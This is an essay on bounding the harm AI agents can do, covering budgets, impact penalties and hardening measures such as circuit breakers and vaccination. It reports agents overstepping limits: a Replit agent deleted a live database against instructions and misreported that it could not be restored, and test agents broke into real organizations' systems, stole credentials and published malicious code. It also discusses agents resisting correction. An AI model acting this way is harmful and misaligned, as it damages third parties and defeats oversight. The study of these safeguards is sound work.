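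This objection is weaker for errors in how a program uses memory, the kind of flaw Anthropic mostly looked for, because an automatic tool can confirm them by making the program crash. When Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 reports from Opus 4.6, all were genuine. The objection is stronger for the thousands of other reports. Contractors had checked 198 of them by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases. But that figure doesn't show how many reports were false alarms, and Carlini and colleagues had already used the model to filter out unimportant ones. The $20,000 also covers only the runs, not the contractors' work.

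Schneier and Lie also reported that Aisle, a security company, had reproduced many of the published findings with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use. This suggests that Mythos Preview is less exceptional than Anthropic implied. But if cheap models can find the same flaws, spending caps are less reassuring, because a small budget can find more of them. However, anyone reproducing a published finding already knows which program contains a flaw, so the cost is closer to the $50 than to the $20,000.

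Anthropic had reasons to present its model as powerful, and it chose which results to publish. It had started a programme with the 50 organizations to repair the flaws, but fewer than 1 percent had been fully fixed, so it could describe only a few of them. Outsiders therefore couldn't check most of its claims at the time.

### The transfer that bounced

A resource limit clearly worked in one test. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. Each pair has a sound task and an almost identical one that contains a reason to stop and refuse or ask a question. The best of 17 models handled both tasks correctly in only 59.5 percent of pairs.

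One of the unsound tasks told the agent to send $5 million from a personal bank account that held $4,825.33. Three models read the balance and ordered the transfer anyway, and the simulated bank refused for lack of funds. Liu and colleagues call this "accidental safety" because the models would have sent the money if the account had held enough.

The accident is a good sign for anyone who sets caps. The harm in a mistaken transfer is the money that leaves the account, so the loss can't exceed the balance, whatever the agent tries. Here the balance limited the possible loss to about a thousandth of what the agent had ordered. Like the legal limits on toxins and plutonium, it worked without anyone predicting the error.

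In the same study, Gemini 3 Flash permanently deleted every file in a folder of documents and, in another task, sent a press release to everyone on a list of journalists and subscribers. It did both without asking for confirmation, although instructions that broad called for it. Neither action drew on a bank balance, so limiting the balance would not have prevented them. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also made $500 transfers without a required check, and a cap high enough to allow ordinary payments would have allowed these too.

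The models weren't much more cautious when an action would change something. They declined or questioned 63 percent of unsound tasks that involved changes such as deleting files, and 62 percent of those that only asked for a report. This is a reason to have limits that don't depend on the agent's judgment, but those limits have to cover the kind of harm the agent can do. The figures come from simulations in which users gave the agents faulty orders, so they show little about agents that set out to cause damage.

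### Incidents with real systems

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders. Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. He had spent several hundred dollars on the agent in the preceding days, but the deletion needed only a command, so even a spending cap of a few cents would probably have allowed it. The agent told him that nobody could restore the data, but he got it back. Replit's chief executive apologized.

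A year later, several developers found that their agents had attacked real organizations during tests of hacking ability. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent AI evaluator, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. A cap on each agent's computation would have had to be very small to limit what 700 of them could do together.

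OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says that in six of those runs, models gained access to the real systems of a total of three organizations. The models had been through safety training, and their instructions described the targets as simulated. A setup mistake had left the test machines connected to the internet.

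- **A company with the same name as a fictional target.** Four runs took passwords and other credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic considered this the most serious of the three cases.
- **A security company.** One run published a harmful software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a company that scans packages for malware, and the agent used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
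- **A company the agent came across by chance.** One run scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The agent stopped by itself when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic didn't publish what the runs cost, so outsiders can't calculate the ratio of effect to spending. But it reported that the models used only basic techniques and exploited no complex flaws, which suggests that the search was short. In the run that published the package, the agent tried and failed to get money to pay for something it wanted, then finished the job without spending any. An empty account stopped the $5 million transfer, where the harm was the transfer itself, but here the lack of money only delayed the agent.

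Some of the damage was easy to undo. The registry's security system removed the package automatically, and companies can replace stolen credentials. A company can't undo the copying of its data, though in this case the copies were in the records of a test and not with a criminal. When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it was working on repairs with two of the organizations and still trying to reach the third.

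The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in the same week. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It intentionally gave them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations.

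| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a public software project, but a maintainer noticed and rejected it. AISI found no real harm from any of the 19 actions, although a few had limited effects. Unusual data leaving the test system alerted AISI's staff, who ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert. The agents had not exceeded any budget. GitHub, which hosts the project, helped remove what the agents had left behind. The report doesn't give the cost of the runs, but staff spent days investigating, so the response probably cost far more than the actions did.

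Nine runs out of 43 is 21 percent. If the runs had been independent, the true rate for Mythos 5 under these conditions would probably lie between 11 and 35 percent. They were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to one long effort by a single agent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The conditions were also unusual, because the challenge was hard and, in some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. AISI wrote that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

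The rates in AISI's test (about one run in 12) and Anthropic's review (about one in 23,500) measure different things. Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got into a real organization's systems, while AISI counted any unauthorized action, including failed attempts. AISI also gave every agent internet access, whereas Anthropic's total includes every run in which access was possible, and most of those may never have touched a real system. By Anthropic's standard, AISI's count might be close to zero.

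Both counts cover only what somebody looked for. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026), Anthropic later extended its search to about 481 million records of its models' work and picked out 9.2 million for closer review. The review found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 entered other organizations' systems in January. Nobody noticed until August, even though Anthropic had a record of what the model did. A business that uses agents without keeping such records would probably miss more.

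## Limits that count consequences instead of consumption

The agents in AISI's test did not exceed any budget, and the command that deleted Lemkin's database used almost no resources. One response is to set a budget that counts the damage each action might do instead of the resources it uses.

### A running account of damage

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, design such an account for companies that run many AI agents at once. In their example, a company has fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, and can tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses in a day. The account works in three steps:

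1. Before an agent places an order, a program outside the agent's control estimates the loss that would remain after refunds, cancellations and other recovery. It charges a deliberately high figure, one that the real loss should exceed only one time in twenty.
2. The program checks that charge against three running totals, one for the agent, one for the group of agents it works in and one for the whole company.
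3. If the charge would push any of the totals over its limit, the program refuses the order. Otherwise it adds the charge to all three, and takes it off again if someone cancels the order.

In the simulation, the company recovers an average of 75 percent of an order's value and loses the rest. One time in twenty it loses more than 52 percent, so each order counts against the company's limit at 52 percent of its value. A $15,000 order uses $7,800 of the limit, which has room for 32 such orders.

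The agent can't choose a lower charge, because the program works out the type of order from the tool and the supplier's system. If the program doesn't recognize the type, it applies the highest charge that could fit. Splitting a large order into small ones doesn't reduce the total charge.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran the simulation 300 times. For 50 of the 1,000 time steps, a price alert made every agent 100 times more likely to order. With limits only on single orders and on how often each agent could buy, no orders were blocked, and losses exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that amount. With the shared account, no run exceeded the tolerance, and losses averaged about 0.48 of it, or $120,000. The 0.48 is the average loss of 25 percent divided by the charge of 52 percent.

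With ten agents, the limits on single orders were enough. Under those limits, losses reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000, while the account kept them near 0.48 times the tolerance throughout. The tolerance stayed at $250,000 while the number of agents grew twentyfold, so losses that began at 2.4 times the tolerance would reach 48 times by growing in proportion to the number of agents.

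Stopping all purchases once losses reached the tolerance worked less well. Losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance if the company learned of them immediately, and at 2.2 times if it learned of them 50 steps late. The account is unaffected by this delay because it blocks orders in advance, but it also blocks useful ones. Only 14 percent of the orders that the alert prompted went through, and once the allowance was used up, ordinary purchases had to wait for the next period.

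### Two different guarantees

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler claim only that, as long as the account works as designed, the declared charges never add up to more than the limit. Real losses stay within the limit only if the charges are right, which the account can't ensure. They tested what happens when the charges are wrong.

| Error in the charges | Runs in which real losses exceeded the tolerance |
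|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Charges half as large as they should be | 32% |
| One event cuts recovery from 75% to 25% for everyone | 59% |
| Colluding agents pass off final transfers as refundable | 77% |

Halving the charges has the same effect as doubling the limit, which led to excess losses in 33 percent of runs. Twice as many orders then go through, and average losses come to about 96 percent of the tolerance, so ordinary bad luck is enough to push losses past it.

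The third error is harder to avoid. When one event makes recovery difficult for everyone, an order loses 75 percent of its value on average, but the account still charges 52 percent, so it shows room when none is left. Raising the charges during the event helped only if the company noticed the event almost immediately. When it noticed five steps late, 39 percent of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and noticing ten steps late was no better than not noticing at all.

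Shared causes of this kind are probably common. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 records of agents from two public benchmarks. When agents with different tasks came across the same planted instruction, on average, 84 percent of them took the same outward action.

Charges that are too high are safer, but they block too many orders. At four times the correct level, only 5 percent of the proposed order value went through. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler still recommend erring in this direction, because people notice blocked orders and can correct the charge, while charges that are too low go unnoticed. They also acknowledge that the simulation makes the method look better than it would in practice, because they constructed the charges themselves. A real company would have to learn the charges from experience, which would be the difficult part.

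### Who sets the prices

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), an earlier proposal for military AI, also uses the term irreversibility budget. Each action gets a score from 0, for actions such as reading a database, to 1, for transmitting an authorization to release a weapon. The agent adds up its scores and must pause for human approval when the total reaches its budget. In an example with eight surveillance drones, each drone has a budget of 5.0 and the group has a budget of 25.0, so the drones can't all use their full budgets.

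Under this rule alone, an agent with a budget of 5.0 could transmit five weapons authorizations before it had to pause. On a scale that stops at 1, the worst possible action counts the same as a hundred actions scored at 0.01, even if it does a million times more harm than any of them. Sahoo does not rely on this rule alone, and acknowledges that the scores and the framework's other measures still need to be calibrated against real data.

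In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) proves a theorem about agents that delegate work to other agents. Every resource has a damage score between 0 and 1, and every agent has a damage allowance. When an agent delegates, its helper gets no permissions the agent lacks and no larger allowance, and the helper's record starts with what the agent has already used. The helper can therefore reach only resources that the agent could have reached. The same holds at each further handover, so a hijacked helper can't exceed the limits it was given.

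Suppose the first agent has an allowance of 1.0 and each handover cuts it to 70 percent of its previous value, the default that Muruaga suggests. The first helper has 0.7, which rules out sending email outside the company (0.78) or changing the main database (0.88). After a second handover, the next helper has 0.49 and can still open a shared team document (0.40). A third handover leaves 0.34, enough for a calendar entry (0.14) but not for the document.

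The proof requires the scores to be the same for every agent in the chain, but not to be correct. If someone had scored outside email at 0.05, the theorem would still hold, and an agent eight handovers down could send the message about the bank. The score also applies to the email system as a whole, so an invoice and a false rumour count the same.

| Proposal | What gets a price | Who sets the price | Who sets the total |
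|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and Bindschaedler | Each type of action, by the loss that remains | Authors of the tools' specifications and a trusted pricing service | The company's budget authority |
| Sahoo | Each action, from 0 to 1 | Developers, checked by the agencies that buy the system | The mission's commander |
| Muruaga | Each resource, from 0 to 1 | Whoever configures the company's systems | The company, from its own assessment of what a failure would cost |

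In all three, people rather than the agent decide how much each action counts against the limit, which deals with agents that lie about their actions. Those people may still be wrong, and they mostly decide before they know what the agent will be doing.

### Penalties inside the agent's goal

Researchers had earlier tried to build the price into the agent's own goal. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed that an AI should maximize

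U = u − μR,

where u measures success at its task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They hoped this would make even a badly chosen task safe. An AI told to make paperclips would make a few more of them and leave everything else alone.

The proposal would measure R by comparing the world in which the AI is turned on with one in which it never was, using millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that took over the world would probably change at least some of them.

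The weight μ is hard to choose. Suppose an acceptable plan has a u of 0.6 and an R of 2, while a dangerous shortcut has a u of 1 and an R of 3. If μ is above one third, both plans score below zero and the AI does nothing. If μ is below one third, the shortcut scores higher. No value of μ makes the AI choose the acceptable plan, so someone gradually lowering μ from a high value would see the AI do nothing and then take the shortcut. Armstrong and Levinstein raised this possibility. They also warned that any visible action by an AI might have wide effects, because people would report it and react to it.

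They also worried that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact, as the fifty purchasing agents did. They described a way to use this deliberately. Two AIs each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid heading for the Earth. Each assumes that the other is switched off, so it expects the laser to miss and counts its own answer as harmless, but the two coordinates together let the laser hit the asteroid.

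Later researchers replaced the billions of facts with measures that a program could calculate. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, proposes penalizing an agent for cutting off situations it could otherwise have reached. If a room has ten possible layouts and pushing a crate into a corner makes four of them impossible, the penalty is 0.4. Naiff and Goel explain that this improves on a simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to where it would have been, because the simpler measure gives every irreversible act the same penalty, however much it destroys.

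*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) penalizes an agent for changing how well it could achieve other goals it might have had. The penalty is the average size of the change across a list of such goals, compared with doing nothing. If pushing the crate lowers the agent's best possible score on one goal from 0.8 to 0.2 and raises it on another from 0.4 to 0.5, the average change is 0.35. Increases count as well as decreases, which discourages the agent from gathering power.

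The researchers tested the method in gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms where an agent moves one square at a time. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate would be stuck. In another, it had to avoid bumping into a person walking back and forth. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the method made agents cautious but effective even when the other goals were random, and it compared favourably with a method based on reachability.

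Designers may still need to know which side effects matter, even though random goals succeeded without that knowledge in a tiny room. Random goals can cover every square of such a room and every position of the crate. In a city, somebody has to decide what the goals refer to, and if the list omits banks, the agent would face little penalty for causing a bank run.

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) showed that an agent that will learn its true goal only later does best by balancing its present reward against its ability to pursue many possible goals. They warned that an agent that values its own options may prevent people from correcting it. Their experiments again used two gridworlds, because a larger test environment was far too big for exact calculation.

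The most recent work, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), adjusts the weight μ while the agent is running and guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This improves on guessing μ, but it doesn't limit how large those outcomes are, so even if only one outcome in ten thousand is undesirable, that one could be the bank run.

Naiff and Goel point out that reachability and attainable utility measure only what the agent itself can do. An agent that the penalty discourages from gaining abilities can still build a separate agent that has them, or persuade a person to act for it.

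### When every act changes everything

Chaos raises a more basic objection to impact penalties. If the AI could trace the position of every air molecule, and those positions were among the facts used to measure R, the world with the AI switched on would never match the world without it. Armstrong and Levinstein's main measure is the largest difference in probability between the two worlds. On that measure, R would be 1 whether the AI bought paper, sent the bank message or sat idle, since even an idle machine warms the air around it. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change which act scores highest, so the AI would behave as if it had no penalty.

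Armstrong and Levinstein replied by counting only broad facts and foreseeable changes. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. If the AI estimated Alice's chance of winning at 50 percent whichever breakfast it served, the choice of apricots had no predictable effect, so R is zero. If it knew that apricots would decide the election, serving them raised Alice's chance from 50 to 100 percent, so R is 0.5.

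This answers the objection, but it makes the penalty depend on what the AI can predict. Naiff and Goel note that an agent's model of the world is always imperfect, and that the agent has an incentive to adopt a model in which its plans look harmless. Even without that incentive, an AI that misjudged its worm as Robert Morris did would give it a small penalty and release it.

### Pricing a message

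The same difficulty affects budgets that a separate program enforces. Suppose one message in 1,000 would start a bank run costing $100 million, the other 999 are harmless, and the company's limit is $250,000 a day. If the pricing program can't tell the messages apart, it has to charge the same for each.

- Under the one-in-twenty rule, the charge is zero, because 999 messages in 1,000 lose nothing. The agent can send as many as it likes.
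- If the charge is the average loss, it is $100,000, and the agent can send two messages a day.
- Mohammadi and Bindschaedler mention another measure, expected shortfall, which here is the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases. It comes to $2 million, so the agent can't send any.

If every message carries the same charge, either the dangerous one gets through or the agent becomes nearly useless. The right charges are zero for 999 messages and $100 million for the other one, and only someone who already knew which message was dangerous could set them. Each action's price has to serve as a sensitivity bound for that action. A quantilizer avoids setting prices but needs a trusted baseline.

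Under a limit that counts consequences, small acts can still have large effects, and the limit depends on a model that predicts those effects. This is an improvement for purchases, because the loss on an order can't be much larger than its price, and a company has records of past refunds. The model can also assign a high impact in advance to known leverage points, such as the only copy of an encryption key or an account that news traders trust.

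A limit on consequences can't count unknown ones. A score based on the Iberian grid's own security calculations would have rated the impact of the Granada trip as small, and a program that scored software updates by type would have rated CrowdStrike's faulty file as a routine update.

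## Removing weak points from the world: before-and-after evidence

A budget for consequences misses weak points that nobody has recorded, so another approach is to reduce the number of weak points. In the guarantee impact ≤ L × s × B / (1 − K), a resource cap lowers B, the agent's budget. People can instead lower s, the disturbance that one unit of spending causes, or K, the share of a disturbance that survives each step. Cutting K from 0.99 to 0.9 lowers the ceiling on impact tenfold for every agent, including those whose owners never set a cap. Engineers call this hardening, and some forms of it have a track record.

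### Trading halts

US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. Exchanges first adopted halts of this kind, known as circuit breakers, in 1988.

The 7 percent halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) reconstructs each of those four days.

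| Date | Halt began | Index at the close, against the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −5.2% |

The group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm, but it consisted of the exchanges, their self-regulatory body and six large financial firms, so it was partly judging its members' own rules. On three of the four days the index still closed below the level that had triggered the halt. That doesn't count against the halts, because prices should fall when the news is bad, and nobody knows what the market would have done without them.

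From 1 January 2016, China halted stock trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 percent. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached both limits within 21 minutes. On 7 January it reached the first limit at 9:42 am and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the system the next day.

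In 1994 the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had described how this could happen. Suppose an investor has to sell 1,000 shares today and would normally sell half in the morning and half in the afternoon. If the index is close to a limit, there may be no trading in the afternoon, so the investor sells everything at once. When many investors do this, they push the index to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect.

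Jian, Zhu and colleagues looked for the magnet effect in second-by-second records of Chinese index futures (*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*). As the index neared a circuit-breaker limit, ordinary volatility and the chance of a further fall stayed about the same, but sudden price jumps became significantly more likely. In a comparison period without the breaker, distance from the same level had no significant effect on jumps. Demand for immediate trades also rose near the limit, but the supply of offers to meet it did not.

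This evidence comes from four trading days, and the market crashed on two of them. Jian and colleagues write that no major economic news explains the falls, although weak manufacturing figures came out on 4 January and the central bank lowered the yuan's official rate on 7 January. Investors were also nervous after the index lost 45 percent the previous summer.

Theory supports the magnet effect more strongly. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled investors who trade to share risk. According to MIT Sloan, they compared the same market with and without a breaker. With the breaker, volatility rose sharply near the trigger, which made a halt more likely. Their data agreed with the model. However, research by the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that traders held back just before the American halts of 2020 and that selling pressure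 eased afterwards. Earlier studies also disagree.

The spacing of the two countries' limits may explain much of this. China's second limit was only two percentage points beyond its first, while the American limits are six points apart, so American investors had less reason to fear that the market would close for the day as soon as it reopened. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trade when volatility, rather than price, passes a set level, and finds in theory that this weakens the magnet effect.

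### Spare capacity and separation in power grids

Under the N-1 rule, a grid must keep working if any single component fails. If two lines that can each carry 1,000 MW connect a city to its power stations, they may carry only 1,000 MW between them, because either might fail. With five such lines, the limit is 4,000 of 5,000 MW, so a well-connected grid leaves a smaller share of its capacity unused.

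Operators in continental Europe also keep 3,000 MW of fast reserve, enough to replace two of the largest generating units if both failed at once. The three disconnections that began the Iberian blackout totaled about 2,010 MW, which was within that reserve, but the reserve did not help because the problem was high voltage.

Nobody can compare large grids that follow the N-1 rule with similar ones that don't, since practically all follow it. Simulations suggest a limit to what such rules achieve. In 2003, Benjamin Carreras and colleagues modelled a grid whose operators added capacity after blackouts while demand kept growing. In their model, some measures that prevented small blackouts made large ones more frequent, because the grid then ran closer to its limits.

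Separation instead reduces the share of a disturbance that crosses from one region to the next. Québec exchanges power with its neighbours mainly through direct-current links, which do not pass on disturbances the way ordinary lines do. During the August 2003 blackout in neighbouring Ontario, nearly all of Québec kept its power. Protective devices can also deliberately split a grid after a disturbance begins. In 2025, they cut Spain and Portugal off from France, and the grid in the rest of Europe kept running.

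Separating a grid from its neighbours protects it from their failures but also limits the power it can import when its own plants fail. In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power plants and gas supplies in Texas, whose grid has few links to others and could import little more than 1,000 MW. Operators cut off as much as 20,000 MW of demand, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

### Vaccines and patches

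Immunization has the clearest arithmetic of any kind of hardening. If each case would infect R others and a share v of people are immune, each case infects only R(1 − v). This falls below 1 when

v > 1 − 1/R.

| R | Share that must be immune |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 15 (about that of measles) | 93% |
| 250 | 99.6% |

In the town of 100,000 where a disease with R = 2 infected about 80,000 people, suppose 40,000 are immune beforehand. R drops to 1.2, and an epidemic infects about 19,000 of the others. With 55,000 immune, R is 0.9, and an outbreak started by one infected visitor averages ten cases. The last 15,000 immunizations therefore prevent a large epidemic, which the first 40,000 did not, but the gain is still finite.

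Whooping cough in Britain offers a before-and-after comparison in which protection fell instead of rising. Fears about the vaccine's safety cut coverage from about 80 percent to about 30 percent in the mid-1970s, and Britain reported more than 100,000 cases in the epidemic of 1977 to 1979.

The last row of the table applies to a worm as fast as Slammer, whose infected machines each found a new victim about every 14 seconds. If it takes an hour to disconnect an infected machine, R is about 250, and stopping the worm requires patching 99.6 percent of machines. If an automatic system disconnects each one within ten seconds, R is 0.7 and the worm dies out without any patches.

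The formula assumes that everyone has a similar number of contacts. When they don't, far fewer need protection if the most connected are protected first. In the earlier network of 100,000 computers, where 1,000 hubs have 500 links each and the rest have 5, protecting the hubs raises the threshold from 0.4 percent to about 33 percent, because half of all links lead to a hub. Reaching the same threshold by protecting computers at random would require protecting about 98,800 of them.

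Defenders need to find the hubs, but outsiders often have no map of the network. In 2003, Reuven Cohen, Shlomo Havlin and Daniel ben-Avraham proposed picking people at random, asking each to name one contact, and vaccinating that contact. In the example, this method finds a hub about half the time, compared with 1 percent of the time when picking machines at random.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

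Software is a harder case because each flaw needs its own repair. In April 2026, Project Glasswing gave about 50 organizations access to the AI model Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme was meant to let defenders search their own software and open-source code for flaws before others had models as capable. Anyone may use open-source code, and volunteers often maintain it.

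Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself. The dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracks the results gave these totals on 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12 percent of the reported flaws and less than 2 percent of the possible ones. The gap between possible flaws and fixes is growing. In early September the dashboard listed 26,153 possible flaws and 421 fixes, so Anthropic's models had found about 57 new possible flaws for each additional fix since the earlier count.

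An update in May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), put the average time to fix a serious flaw at two weeks. That figure is probably too low because it leaves out unfinished repairs, and only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then had a fix. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic described human capacity to check, report and fix flaws as the bottleneck.

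VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, is more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, and about 1,650 entries that duplicated other reports. The developers of curl, a tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor. Anthropic's 94 percent rate of confirmed flaws includes real flaws that someone had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3 percent. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, again objected to how little detail Anthropic had released.

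These criticisms lower the count of serious flaws, but they also imply a worse bottleneck, because maintainers have to read the false and duplicate reports too. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that monthly messages to the security inbox of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, rose from about nine to about 70.

Organizations that can fix their own code do much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of another Anthropic tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

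No study yet shows whether Glasswing has reduced attacks. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. The flaws could have been of little use to attackers, or keeping them secret until a fix was ready could have worked. If all the remaining flaws are equally easy to find, fixing 2 percent of them raises the effort an attacker needs to find each one by only about 2 percent. Fixing 90 percent would raise it tenfold.

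### Two people for one decision

Some organizations protect a decision by requiring two people to carry it out. In an American Minuteman missile control centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. If each officer would wrongly turn the key one time in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both do so one time in a million. If the second officer follows the first in 1 percent of cases, the figure rises to about one in 91,000.

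Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give about 5,000 doses of medicine in an Australian children's hospital, where the rules required a second nurse to check most doses. The second nurse almost always knew the first nurse's answer before checking it. Doses checked this way had about as many errors as doses that one nurse checked alone. The study was observational, so it can't rule out that nurses took more care over the difficult doses, but it suggests that a second check does little to reduce errors unless the second person works independently.

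On 13 January 2018, a Hawaii emergency worker who mistook a drill for a real attack sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The correction took 38 minutes, partly because nobody had prepared one. The state then required two people to send such a warning, which made a false alarm harder to send by mistake, and prepared a cancellation message so that a false alarm could be corrected sooner.

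Two-person rules also don't apply at the top of the chain of command. The officers who carry out an American launch order must follow them, but the president can give the order without anyone's consent.

### When nothing can be undone

Halts, cancellation messages and registry clean-ups all act after the trigger. Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) that no such measure can replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, but the paper gives their own preliminary views.

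One paper starts from a formula that banks use for bad loans and calculates the expected harm from an agent as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times how far it spreads. For most harms, a firm can compensate for a high probability by detecting the action quickly and reversing it, but the paper proves that no amount of detection or reversal keeps the worst losses from irreversible harm within an acceptable limit.

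A later chapter gives a version that runs over time, in which the chance of eventually suffering an irreversible event depends only on the rate at which such events arise, not on the policy for monitoring and intervening. At a constant rate of 1 percent a year, the chance over ten years is about 9.5 percent however good the monitors are. Halving the rate lowers that chance to about 4.9 percent.

Nagaraj and Lee also consider many agents that share one AI model. If 100 agents each fail 1 percent of the time independently, they almost never all fail together. If they fail because of a flaw in the shared model, all of them fail together 1 percent of the time, and adding agents does not reduce the risk. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend limiting in advance how many firms depend on any single model.

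The paper's conclusions depend heavily on two assumptions. Axiom A3 holds that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, and Assumption 4.12 holds, roughly, that monitoring does not change when an irreversible event happens. Both fit the release of a secret well, but they fit badly when an action can be delayed for review, so the theorem may not apply to it. For example, a bank can hold a transfer for a day while someone checks it, and users can wait three days before installing a software update.

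Nagaraj and Lee call their numerical parameters "illustrative" and leave fitting the model to real data as an open problem. Their paper therefore supports a ranking of measures against irreversible harm, but not an estimate of how much prevention is enough.

### What can go wrong

Protecting one weak point can shift attacks to others. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler (1993) studied terrorism before and after American airports introduced metal detectors in 1973. Hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar result in theory, where better detection pushes an attacker with a fixed amount of effort towards the irreversible targets. This is a reason to protect the worst points first. Displacement is still an improvement if the substitute attack does less harm, and it does not occur with accidents, because nobody is choosing a target.

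Repairs can also trigger large harms. In 1955, some batches of the new polio vaccine contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. CrowdStrike's faulty file was a security update. The American trading halts depend on one company's calculation of the S&P 500, so the working group asked for a second, independent calculation. A software fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers, who compare the old code with the new and attack users who have not yet updated. Releasing a repair to a small group first limits these risks but leaves everyone else unprotected for longer.

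A list of weak points is never complete. A grid with 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs that could fail together, and firebreaks placed to fit past fires leave other places exposed. By the Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem, every balanced voting rule leaves at least one voter with some influence. However, some measures work without a list. Direct-current links block disturbances that nobody predicted, and a population with R below 1 is protected against introductions of the disease from any source.

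Small actions can also be useful because they have large effects. A worker can stop a machine by pressing a button, and one message can warn a whole coast about a tsunami. Designers can often restrict harmful actions while keeping useful ones easy by requiring two people to start something dangerous but letting one person stop it. Even then, stopping something by mistake does harm, and requiring a second signature on a missile warning uses up some of the few minutes people have to take shelter. No way of voting is inherently safe, so election rules instead limit each person to one vote.

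### What it costs, and who pays

Caps are cheap to enforce, and their main cost falls on whoever owns the agent. Hardening usually costs more, and often someone else pays.

| Measure | Main cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on an agent | Useful work that the agent cannot do | The agent's owner |
| Trading halt | Trades that cannot happen in time | Investors |
| Spare grid capacity | Lines and plants that stand partly idle | Electricity customers |
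| Vaccination | Vaccine, staff, rare side effects | Governments and the people vaccinated |
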